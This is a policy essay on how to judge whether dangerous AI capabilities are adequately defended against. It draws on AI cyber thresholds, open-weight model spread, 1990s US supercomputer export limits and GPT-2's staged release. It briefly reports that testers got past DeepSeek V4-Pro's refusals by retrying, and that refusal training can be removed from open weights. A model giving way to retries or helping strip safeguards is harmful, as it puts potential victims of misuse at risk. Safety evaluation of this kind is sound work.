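# What evidence would show that a dangerous AI capability is adequately defended against

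## What it means for a capability to be defended against

AI developers test their models for abilities that could help someone cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software or working out how to produce a pathogen. A capability threshold is a stated level of such an ability at which a developer or a government requires extra protection or restricts access. Above the threshold, the developer may train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type, or sell access only to vetted customers. Raising a threshold means deciding that an ability no longer needs these measures.

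Developers set most thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with over 100 contributors, counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety policy in 2025. Most such policies remain voluntary. In them, a company promises to apply a certain protection if tests find a certain ability.

The promises differ in what triggers them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules on cyberattacks at three leading developers. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it can automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems whose owners have deliberately secured them) or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to produce "additional expected harm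 at severe scale". Anthropic deferred the question of a threshold in one version of its policy and dropped the cyberattack category from the February 2026 version.

Better defences affect these rules differently. Google DeepMind's wording depends on expected harm, which falls as software gets harder to attack, so an unchanged model should in principle be able to drop back below the threshold. OpenAI's rule lists things a model can do, and it depends on the state of the world's defences mainly through the word "hardened". *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises industry thresholds for often leaving unclear whether a company is rating the model alone or the model together with its surroundings, including the user's skill.

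### Why a restricted ability does not stay rare

Developers set these thresholds at a fixed level of ability, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests (benchmarks). That cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The cost falls by about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a level, and by 32% a quarter two years later. So the cost of a newly restricted ability is likely to be falling at its fastest.

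The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, and Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The direction is not in dispute, but the rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year.

There is more direct evidence for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models security puzzles to solve and simulated company networks to break into. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in mid-2026, compares costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task at list prices, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model released five months later, cost 28 cents.

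A company that sells cheap access to its own model can still monitor its users and cut them off. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control by publishing the model's parameters, which anyone may download, alter and run. AISI stresses that the loss is permanent. Filters and monitoring require control over access, and anyone with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse requests.

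Open models trail the leading closed ones by months. AISI put the gap in hacking ability at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The gap is shorter on a general index of ability. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open model on 3 December 2026 matched the score a closed one had reached 93 days earlier. None of these figures measures how long an ability takes to reach everyone. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would lengthen the gap. The largest open models also need substantial computing power and expertise to run, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that misuse of frontier open models is concentrated among well-resourced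 actors, at least at first.

### Adapting to a capability that has spread

If restriction can only delay the spread of a capability, someone has to prepare for when it is common. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard version of this argument. It traces harm through five steps: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it harmfully, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Most AI safety policy acts on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected damage from a given set of capabilities that have spread to a given extent.

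They sort adaptation into three kinds of intervention and run one example through all of them, a criminal who uses AI to write tailored phishing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. The company could make it harder for outsiders to find the names and contact details of its staff.
- Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. The company could train staff to recognise phishing, or let only a handful of people open sensitive files.
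- Remedy limits the damage after a success. The company could keep false and misleading documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer of the stolen files cannot trust them.

They argue for shifting effort this way partly because models keep getting cheaper to train. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. Rules tied to a fixed level of ability would therefore have to cover more and smaller developers every year, eventually perhaps private individuals. Restrictions also fail when small teams cheaply remove a model's protections or thieves steal its weights. And they hinder good uses along with bad ones, since a model that refuses questions about virology is less useful to students as well as terrorists.

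The weak point of adaptation is that it can be slow. Bernardi and colleagues concede that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They use their examples to illustrate the framework and don't claim that any particular measure works. The last step in their adaptation cycle is to measure the effect of whatever society has put in place.

Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide spread. Toner separates policies aimed at the frontier (whatever the best models can do at the moment) from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. Governments can track frontier training because it takes enormous computing clusters. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper,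 so an indefinite ban on it would have to become more invasive each year while achieving less. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner would lengthen the buffer through modest restraint, such as a delay before open release, and through better forecasts of which dangerous abilities are coming. Defenders would use the time to, for example, help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. She does not promise that this will be enough. The buffer may prove too short, or a new technique may suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking. By AISI's figures, the buffer for hacking is now about half a year, which gives a water company little time to replace old control equipment.

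Sytsma (2026), at the American research institute RAND, puts similar reasoning into an economic model in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*. Each actor weighs the value of a capability against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth getting, so a control can weaken even if the policy stays the same. Measures that raise the cost, such as export controls, change the decision only for actors who were close to indifferent, and only for a limited time. Sytsma would use that time to secure the specific inputs needed to turn an AI capability into harm, since those may stay scarce after the models no longer are. The framework is stylised, and it explains why controls weaken but doesn't predict when a particular control will.

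Judging whether a capability is defended against requires distinguishing safeguards from defences. A safeguard is a protection on the AI model or on access to it, such as refusals, filters or vetting of users. A defence is a protection in the world that an attacker would turn the model on, such as patched software, bank checks or vaccines. (Bernardi and colleagues use "defence" only for the middle of their three interventions, but here it covers all three.) A safeguard restricts only the users of the model that carries it, and sometimes not even them. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. A patched server resists the patched attack whichever model the attacker uses. Defences take longer to put in place, though, because patching depends on thousands of owners acting separately, whereas a developer can switch on a safeguard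 for every customer on release day.

When no misuse occurs, it is easy to confuse a capability that is defended against with one that is only safeguarded. Suppose a developer restricts a hacking tool to vetted firms and sees no misuse for a year. Good defences could explain that record, but so could the restriction, even if defences were poor. The record is therefore weak evidence that the restriction could be lifted safely.

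### Three reasons for raising a threshold

A developer may decide that it overestimated the danger, which is a claim about the model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains how such errors arise. Risk depends on how a model's capabilities, attackers' behaviour and the vulnerabilities of real systems interact, so a higher benchmark score does not translate directly into harm. A company that set its threshold by a benchmark may find that people with the model do no better at the dangerous task than people without it. If that finding holds, the threshold was wrong from the start, regardless of the state of the world's defences.

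A different argument is that the capability is available elsewhere anyway. This argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. If a free model can do the same thing, a restriction burdens honest users and stops few criminals. OpenAI, whose written rules let it relax safeguards under certain conditions, uses marginal risk to tie its assessments to what other developers do. The argument has merit, but developers can repeat it for every new model. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* objects that most frameworks compare a new model with earlier AI systems when they should compare it with people working without AI. Measured against earlier systems, each increase in risk looks small, and companies can gradually start to treat an intolerable risk as normal. Even where the argument is sound, harm can still be severe and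 rising, because the argument concerns only how much of that harm one company's restriction could prevent.

Only the remaining reason, that defences now suffice, is a claim of adequate defence. It means that people can use the model to attempt the harmful act, and protections in the world will keep the damage to an acceptable level. Anthropic wrote in an earlier policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that by the time a model reached certain abilities, there might be evidence that stricter protection was unnecessary, for example because similar abilities could help defenders. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, go further and make "societal resilience" one of four factors that determine how large a safety margin an open release needs.

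An announcement can mix the three claims, but different evidence would refute each. A controlled trial in which novices with the model succeed and those without it fail would refute the claim that the danger was overestimated. It would not refute the claim about defences, since attacks that succeed against an unprotected test system may still fail against a protected one.

### The arithmetic of harm

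To say that defences suffice is to say something about a quantity, and the quantity has a simple structure:

**yearly harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success**

Anterola and colleagues calculate this product for each type of attack and then add the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, further split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes. They model harm because, in their view, a capability threshold does not measure risk, so it cannot show how much a protection reduces risk or whether the protection is enough.

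Total harm can rise even as defences improve, because it depends on the number of attempts as well as the success rate. In an invented example, attackers make 10,000 attempts in a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. That is 200 successes and $10 million in harm. The next year, better defences halve the success rate to 1%, but cheap tools triple the attempts to 30,000. The result is 300 successes and $15 million in harm.

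Someone could truthfully use those numbers to argue either that the defences worked or that they fell short. The defences kept losses below the $30 million that the tripled attempts would have cost at the old success rate, but harm still rose by half. To keep harm level, they would have had to cut the success rate to a third of its old value, about 0.67%.

Whether defences are adequate depends on the comparison. The defences in the example fall short when compared with the previous year, but they might easily pass against a fixed ceiling. California's SB 53, for example, is concerned with catastrophes that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. For a decision about a restriction, the useful comparison is between harm with the restriction and harm without it, in the same year and with the same defences. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier for how a developer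 releases a model, which is 1 for ordinary public access, less for vetted access, and possibly more for open weights. A decision to relax a restriction depends most on this multiplier, but they call their values illustrative and rate the evidence on release conditions as the weakest in the model.

Equally good defences can reduce an attack's success rate by a lot or rather little, depending on which stage they protect. Attackers can often get into a network by more than one route, and they need only one to work. If phishing works one time in ten and an unpatched flaw also works one time in ten, independently, the attacker gets in 19% of the time. Staff training that halves the success of phishing reduces this only to 14.5%. After entry, the attacker has to complete every remaining stage, so the probabilities multiply, and halving the chance of success at any one stage halves the chance that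 the whole attack succeeds.

The loss per successful attack can also change. Murray and colleagues allow for the possibility that AI lets attackers go after larger and better-defended victims, so that each success does more damage. They modeled nine kinds of attack, using estimates from security experts for one of them and language models in place of experts to produce estimates at scale. In seven of the nine, 2025-level AI raised total expected harm, and no single factor accounted for the rise. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage varied far more than estimates of the chance of success, and this pattern may be more durable than the numbers themselves.

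### What each kind of evidence can measure

Three kinds of evidence are relevant to the product. Outcome evidence is data on actual harm, such as losses, breaches or injuries. Deployment evidence is data on how widely a defence is used. Stress-test evidence comes from attacks on defences under test conditions, often by a red team (people or programs that attack a system with permission).

| Evidence | What it informs | What it leaves open |
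|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The product of all three terms, and the loss per success in recorded cases | Which term moved, and how much harm nobody reported |
| Deployment | The success rate, through the share of targets that have the defence | Whether the defence holds against a capable attacker |
| Stress-test | The success rate against a target that has the defence | How many targets have it, and how often real attackers will try |

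Outcome evidence is the only kind that records harm itself, but it is badly incomplete. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues compare those losses with an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The larger figure is worldwide and includes spending on security, so they treat the reported losses as a lower bound. Total losses also don't show how much each factor contributed. In the worked example, losses rise from $10 million to $15 million, and a reader could not tell from this that the defences had become twice as good.

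Deployment and stress-test evidence are most useful together. Suppose red teams find that a patch cuts the success rate from 2% to 0.2% wherever owners install it. The average rate then depends on how many install it. Halving the average requires about 56% of targets to have the patch, and holding harm at $10 million while attempts triple requires about 74%. The average barely falls if an excellent patch reaches only a tenth of machines, or if a useless one reaches all of them. These figures assume that attackers choose targets at random. If they can scan for unpatched machines, real harm will be higher than the average implies.

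Stress test results also depend on the test conditions. AISI's best-known cyber range is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It has no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that completes the attack has shown that it can carry out the steps in sequence. The test doesn't measure how often the model would succeed against a firm with a security team on watch, which is what a claim of adequate defence depends on.

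The remaining factor is the number of attempts, which tripled in the example and decided the result. No test can measure this number in advance, because it depends on how many people want to attack and what an attack costs them. Complaints to the police are mostly about attacks that worked. Companies that block attacks may keep logs, but these rarely show whether an AI model was involved.

The three kinds of evidence also arrive at different times. A red team can report before a model's release and patching data can accumulate week by week, but loss figures come last. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", since acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. The FBI's loss figures for 2024 came out in 2025. Because open models are 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, a new ability can become free to download before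 the first annual loss figures that might reflect it are published.

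## United States export limits on fast computers, 1990s to 2006

In the 1990s the United States government applied a capability threshold to computers. A company needed a licence to sell a machine above a set speed to countries such as China, India and Russia, because a machine that forecasts weather can also help design aircraft and simulate nuclear explosions. Presidents raised the limit seven times between 1993 and 2002. From November 1997 a law required them to justify the increases to Congress.

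The limits were set in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Regulators calculated a computer's MTOPS with a formula instead of timing it on a real task, so 10,000 MTOPS meant a theoretical ten billion operations a second. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors (now the Government Accountability Office), warned that the figure indicated raw speed, not how well a machine would run a given program. An Intel 386, a desktop chip of the 1980s, had a speed of about 6 MTOPS. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, put most new desktop computers of 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000.

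From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. The first tier held close allies, and the fourth held countries such as Iran and North Korea, to which exports were almost entirely banned. Most of the argument was about the third tier, which included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. The table shows the speed above which a sale needed a licence. The first two rows apply to all destinations and the later rows to tier 3.

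| Date | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | the same |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, and most of the rise came after mid-1999.

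### The reasons for raising it

The government's usual reason for raising the limits was that fast computers had become too common to control. The 1996 increase drew on a Stanford University study, commissioned by the Departments of Commerce and Defense, that described rapid technical progress and the spread of fast machines around the world. In July 1999 President Clinton cited the speed of change in the computer industry. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the rule that put the limit of 28,000 MTOPS into force, gives "continuing technological advancement" as its reason. The report for January 2001 cited clustering, the linking of many ordinary computers so that they work as one fast machine. For January 2002 the reason was a new kind of server with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS and was expected by the administration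 to be widely on sale within months.

Officials nearly always justified raising this threshold by arguing that the capability was available elsewhere, and hardly ever by arguing that anyone had countered its military uses. In 1999 they acknowledged in a report to Congress that computers in the newly freed range could help with advanced aircraft design, radar and sensors for hunting submarines, and that these uses would call for controls if the machines were not so widespread. They came closest to playing down the danger in December 2001, when they wrote that fast computers would be of little or no value to countries without the expertise to use them. That argument did not apply to China and Russia, which had the expertise according to the administration's own reports of 2000.

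### What Congress required

Before late 1997, a president could raise the limit without publishing any evidence. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion to the report on speed and foreign supply, noted that no law required even an analysis of whether other countries sold such machines.

Congress changed this in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998, which became law on 18 November 1997. Section 1211 started from a level of 2,000 MTOPS. A company that wanted to sell a faster computer to a tier 3 country had to notify the Commerce Department, and if any of five agencies objected in writing within ten days, the company needed a licence. The president could set a new level, but only by sending Congress a report and then waiting 180 days. The text of the section, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces, says that the report must, at a minimum:

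- address how far computers between the old level and the new one "are available from other countries";
- address "all potential uses of military significance" for computers at the new level;
- assess the effect of those uses on US national security interests.

The act sets no standard for any of these topics. It does not specify how available a computer must be or require a finding that security will be unharmed. Congress did not have to approve the change either. Under a literal reading of the act, a report that predicted serious damage to national security would have started the same waiting period as a reassuring one.

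The wait applied only to the level at which exporters had to give notice, which matched the limit for military buyers. In July 1999 the civilian limit therefore rose to 12,300 MTOPS at once, while the military limit and the notice level could not rise until early 2000. The delay was still long for this industry. *HR 3680*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill of 2000, proposed cutting it to 30 days, and that October Congress settled on 60.

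### What the auditors found

GAO reviewed the justifications repeatedly, and a later law required it to do so. Its first review under the 1998 act, *Export Controls* (1999), found that the administration had addressed foreign supply and military uses but not the effect on national security. The administration had instead discussed how much national security depended on a strong American computer industry.

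The auditors also challenged the central claim, that these machines were so "widely available" as to be "uncontrollable". Neither law nor regulation defined the two terms, so the auditors could not tell whether a given computer met the test. The figure of 12,300 MTOPS roughly matched a machine with eight of the Intel Pentium processors due in 2000. Eight-processor machines had only reached the market that summer, and three of the largest sellers said customers could not add processors without the manufacturer's help. The administration had cited German and Japanese makers as foreign competition, but both countries had their own export controls. GAO recommended that the Commerce Department define the two terms. Commerce replied that the terms required judgment and that it would explore whether definitions would be useful.

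The evidence was tested most directly when the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS. The administration's report named ten companies as producers of 32-processor Itanium servers in early 2002. GAO contacted all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that, as of May, only Unisys was making one. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans, for lack of software and customers. According to a market research firm, no company shipped such a server in the first quarter of 2002.

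The forecast had come from the industry, whose trade coalition asked for the increase in August 2001. Export rules provide for a formal study of whether foreign suppliers sell comparable products in quantity, but Commerce did not do one. Officials told the auditors that industry had made its case informally, and senior officials said the department lacked the resources for a study. There was little commercial urgency. In 2001 Commerce received 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved all but one.

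GAO learned that computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs. Defense officials said that the new level was based on the market and the administration's view of what it could control, not on military applications. The report again did not assess what China or Russia might do with the machines, although other parts of the government had studied this. In 2001 the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers. An intelligence assessment from the same year warned that fast computers could reduce or remove the visible signs of a weapons programme, such as live tests.

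### The government's replies

Commerce rejected the criticism in 2002 and said its review had been thorough. It acknowledged that the market for the new servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but argued that controls had to reflect how much computing power was available overall, including through clusters. GAO's auditors had themselves called the control system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000), because it could not stop countries from linking many uncontrolled computers into one that exceeded the limit.

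I think the State Department's answer was better than the report it defended. The department accepted that the analysis had gaps but denied that they mattered to the conclusion. It argued that weapons design did not need enormous speed in real time, so designers could do most of the work on uncontrolled computers and would only wait slightly longer. The American nuclear laboratories were themselves moving to clusters of generally available workstations.

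That argument was about what the restriction achieved, and evidence could have tested it. The government's evidence was mixed. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the single machines American companies sold, and concluded that foreign use of clusters did not justify lifting controls on all classes of fast computer. Officials within the department disagreed about this. GAO added that clusters were slower and hard to run, and that the new limit let China and Russia avoid both problems. But the president's report had not included the State Department's argument, so Congress could not weigh it before the limit rose.

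### A new unit in 2006

By 2006, hardly anyone defended MTOPS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes its flaws. The formula counted arithmetic on short numbers, which cheap chips did very quickly to handle sound and video, so it overstated their power for scientific work by up to a factor of two. It also failed to distinguish clusters of mass-market chips from vector computers, which are specialised machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Vector computers mattered more for national security.

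The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a machine's peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others, and is measured in weighted teraflops. A teraflop is a trillion high-precision operations a second. With the limit at 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector computer needed a licence if its peak rate exceeded about 0.83 teraflops, while an ordinary cluster could reach 2.5 teraflops without one.

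In April 2005, the United States proposed the limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, which adopted it that December. The president reported to Congress on 3 February 2006, and the rule took effect on 24 April. The Bureau of Industry and Security based the limit partly on benchmark tests by the Departments of Defense and Energy, and partly on the Chinese clusters already listed in the Top500, a public ranking of the world's fastest computers.

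This exercise was more careful than the one in 2001, and the new formula at least focused on the machines that mattered most. But according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold Does Not Fully* (2006), the report to Congress did not fully address any of the three required topics. Officials had collected plenty of data but had not recorded how they derived 0.75 from it, so outsiders could not check the derivation. The Top500 also relied on what the machines' owners reported. The report to Congress also omitted that, of the 29 computers Commerce had licensed for export with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would need no licence under the new limit.

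The Defense Department answered that a full list of military uses was impractical because there were so many and computing changed so fast. The department may well have been right. GAO replied that the administration had not told Congress this or asked it to change the law.

### What the duty to justify an increase achieved

The 1998 act made the government put its claims in writing, where others could check them. The prediction about Itanium servers would otherwise have appeared only in a trade group's letter. Because officials had to name the companies, the auditors could show within months that the prediction was wrong. The act also led the government to admit in 1999 that the computers freed from export limits had serious military uses.

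Congress never got an adequate assessment of what those uses would do to national security, which was the hardest of the three topics and the one most relevant to whether the limit could safely rise. Poor reports had no consequence, and the auditors' reviews came out after the limits had changed. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS took effect on 5 March 2002, and the auditors published their review that August. In 2006 their review came out two months after the new rule. They had suggested in 2002 that Congress insist on full compliance before any further change, but four years later they found the same gaps. Congress still kept the reporting requirement. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing it, and in 2017 the president delegated the reports to the Secretary of Commerce.

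The government was broadly right about where computing was going. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop was three to six times faster than the 1996 military limit, so keeping that limit would have meant requiring export licenses for office computers. But its evidence on timing was weak, and raising the limits a year or two early gave other countries access to machines they could not easily build or buy elsewhere. GAO concluded in 1998 that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

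Hardly anyone collected evidence of outcomes, so it is hard to tell whether raising the limits did any harm. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the United States approved the export of 4,092 fast computers to tier 3 countries, including 1,924 to China. A 1998 act required officials to check after delivery where each machine was and how it was being used. But the Chinese government decided when inspectors could visit, and by January 2002 more than 700 checks in China were outstanding, some on computers that had since become too slow to fall under the controls. In *High Performance Computers* (1999), the House Select Committee judged that China had been using such computers for nuclear weapons work. With so many checks undone, nobody could establish how much the American machines had contributed.

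## GPT-2 and the removal of persuasion from OpenAI's framework

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld a text generator called GPT-2. Propaganda and disinformation were among its main worries about the model, which it released in full nine months later. No law required the company to justify either decision, and it chose its own evidence for both. It also chose its own evidence in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the list of risks for which it sets capability thresholds.

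### Why OpenAI withheld the model

GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word of a text, so it could continue almost any opening for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

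OpenAI had evidence of what GPT-2 could do but no evidence of harm. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and admitted it was unsure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it would only limit who had it at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. This is close to Toner's later idea of an adaptation buffer.

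Many language researchers objected. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction from academics, who thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. The digital rights group EFF criticised the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

### Four releases in nine months

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Some of OpenAI's reasons for releasing at that point |
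|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar one |
| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, and several groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | Little gain in credibility over the previous size, and no strong evidence of misuse |

Some of the August evidence, however, favored caution. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the post announcing the larger release, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

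OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, according to Synced (2019). Other organisations had released larger models since August, so withholding this one offered less protection than before. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

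### The evidence for full release

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) presents OpenAI's case and work by outside partners. One partner study was a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three largest GPT-2 models, each story continuing the first sentence of the same *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 online respondents each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the mean scores were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model.

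OpenAI concluded that the last step added little and became more inclined to release. The gap between the two largest models was not statistically significant, but Kreps and McCain presumed it would become so with more respondents. The full model's stories also got perfect marks from 19 of 200 readers, against 14 for the smaller model. A propagandist can generate many stories and publish only the best, so the quality of a model's best stories may matter more than its average.

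The comparison also favoured release because OpenAI had already published the 774-million-parameter model in August. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticises this kind of comparison. Over the two steps from the 355-million-parameter model to the full one, credibility rose by 0.84 points. Some respondents suspected "fake news", but none said they thought a machine had written the story.

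Machines spotted the text better than people did, but not well enough. OpenAI trained a detector that recognised the full model's output with about 95% accuracy on test sets that were half human writing and half GPT-2. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1% of them from GPT-2, and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would flag 9,500 generated posts and 49,500 written by people, so people would have written about five out of six flagged posts. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

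The 95% figure also depended on an opponent who did nothing to make detection harder. Some detectors' accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on text generated with different settings from those they had trained on. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, another of the four partners, trained GPT-2 further on jihadist, white supremacist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings. These models produced propaganda that was fairly consistent with its sources, and an existing detector called Grover missed most of it. The centre concluded that real-time detection of fake extremist text "remains unrealistic".

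Detection counts as a defence here because a website can apply it to any post, whoever generated it. OpenAI therefore had stress-test evidence that one defence was inadequate. Solaiman and colleagues were somewhat reassured by the other defences that large platforms use. These platforms catch abuse mainly through signals such as how many accounts share an internet address or how fast someone posts, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. The argument was sensible, but it relied on conversations with experts and the platforms' public statements. Nobody had tested those signals by running a GPT-2 spam campaign against a platform.

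### What "no strong evidence of misuse" could establish

OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by watching public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials, and built its own demonstrations of misuse. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they seemed to know little about machine learning. Fewer people were discussing it by mid-May, and OpenAI attributed the early interest to press coverage. It saw a handful of explicit plans but found no one sharing malicious code.

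The method was suited to observing amateurs, who talk in public. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and acknowledged that the most skilled tier, which includes government-backed groups, is notoriously hard to observe. OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to that tier, and it also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

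Nine quiet months on the forums are decent evidence against widespread amateur misuse of the model but poor evidence against misuse by a few competent people. If, for illustration, each person misusing it had a one in twenty chance of leaving a trace that OpenAI would notice, ten such people would leave no trace about 60% of the time, and fifty about 8% of the time. In its report, OpenAI similarly judged the threat from lower-tier actors less immediate than it had thought, but did not rule out work by criminal groups or states.

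The watchers were also looking for discussion of GPT-2 rather than its output, so they would have missed a spammer who posted machine-written reviews without talking about it. The record could not cover public use of the full model, because OpenAI had shared it only with partners. The 774-million-parameter model had been public only since August, which left little time for anyone to build a tool around it.

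The better arguments for release did not depend on the monitoring. Others could build the model, and some had published similar ones, so withholding it would have prevented little. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. This marginal risk argument was sound in November 2019.

The nine-month delay was also meant to buy time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). OpenAI published a large set of GPT-2 outputs and the code of its detector, which helped researchers working on detection, but it did not measure whether any platform or newspaper had become better protected by November. The delay worked only because nobody leaked the model. Stability AI tried a similar approach with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked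 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Persuasion as a tracked risk

Four years after GPT-2, OpenAI made persuasion a formal category. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed it with hacking, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and defined four levels:

- At the low level, a model's content is as persuasive as a low-quality article.
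- At medium, it matches typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. OpenAI compared this to hiring "a large, very cheap, and moderately skilled workforce".
- At high, it matches a "country-wide change agent", someone who could dramatically affect an election.
- At critical, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rated above medium after safeguards. The company described the levels as speculative, and it was hard to say how to test for a country-wide change agent. But the category committed OpenAI to measuring persuasion before release.

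The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, dropped persuasion and left it out of the new "research categories", a second list for risks that need more study. In a one-paragraph explanation, OpenAI said that its rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views, that it had safeguards to back those rules, and that it investigated misuse such as covert influence operations. It believed that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and was contributing to those by helping to lead C2PA, a group concerned with the origin of digital content, and by supporting state bills on labelling AI content. It also said the framework was now reserved for risks that met a specific definition of severe harm, which persuasion did not meet.

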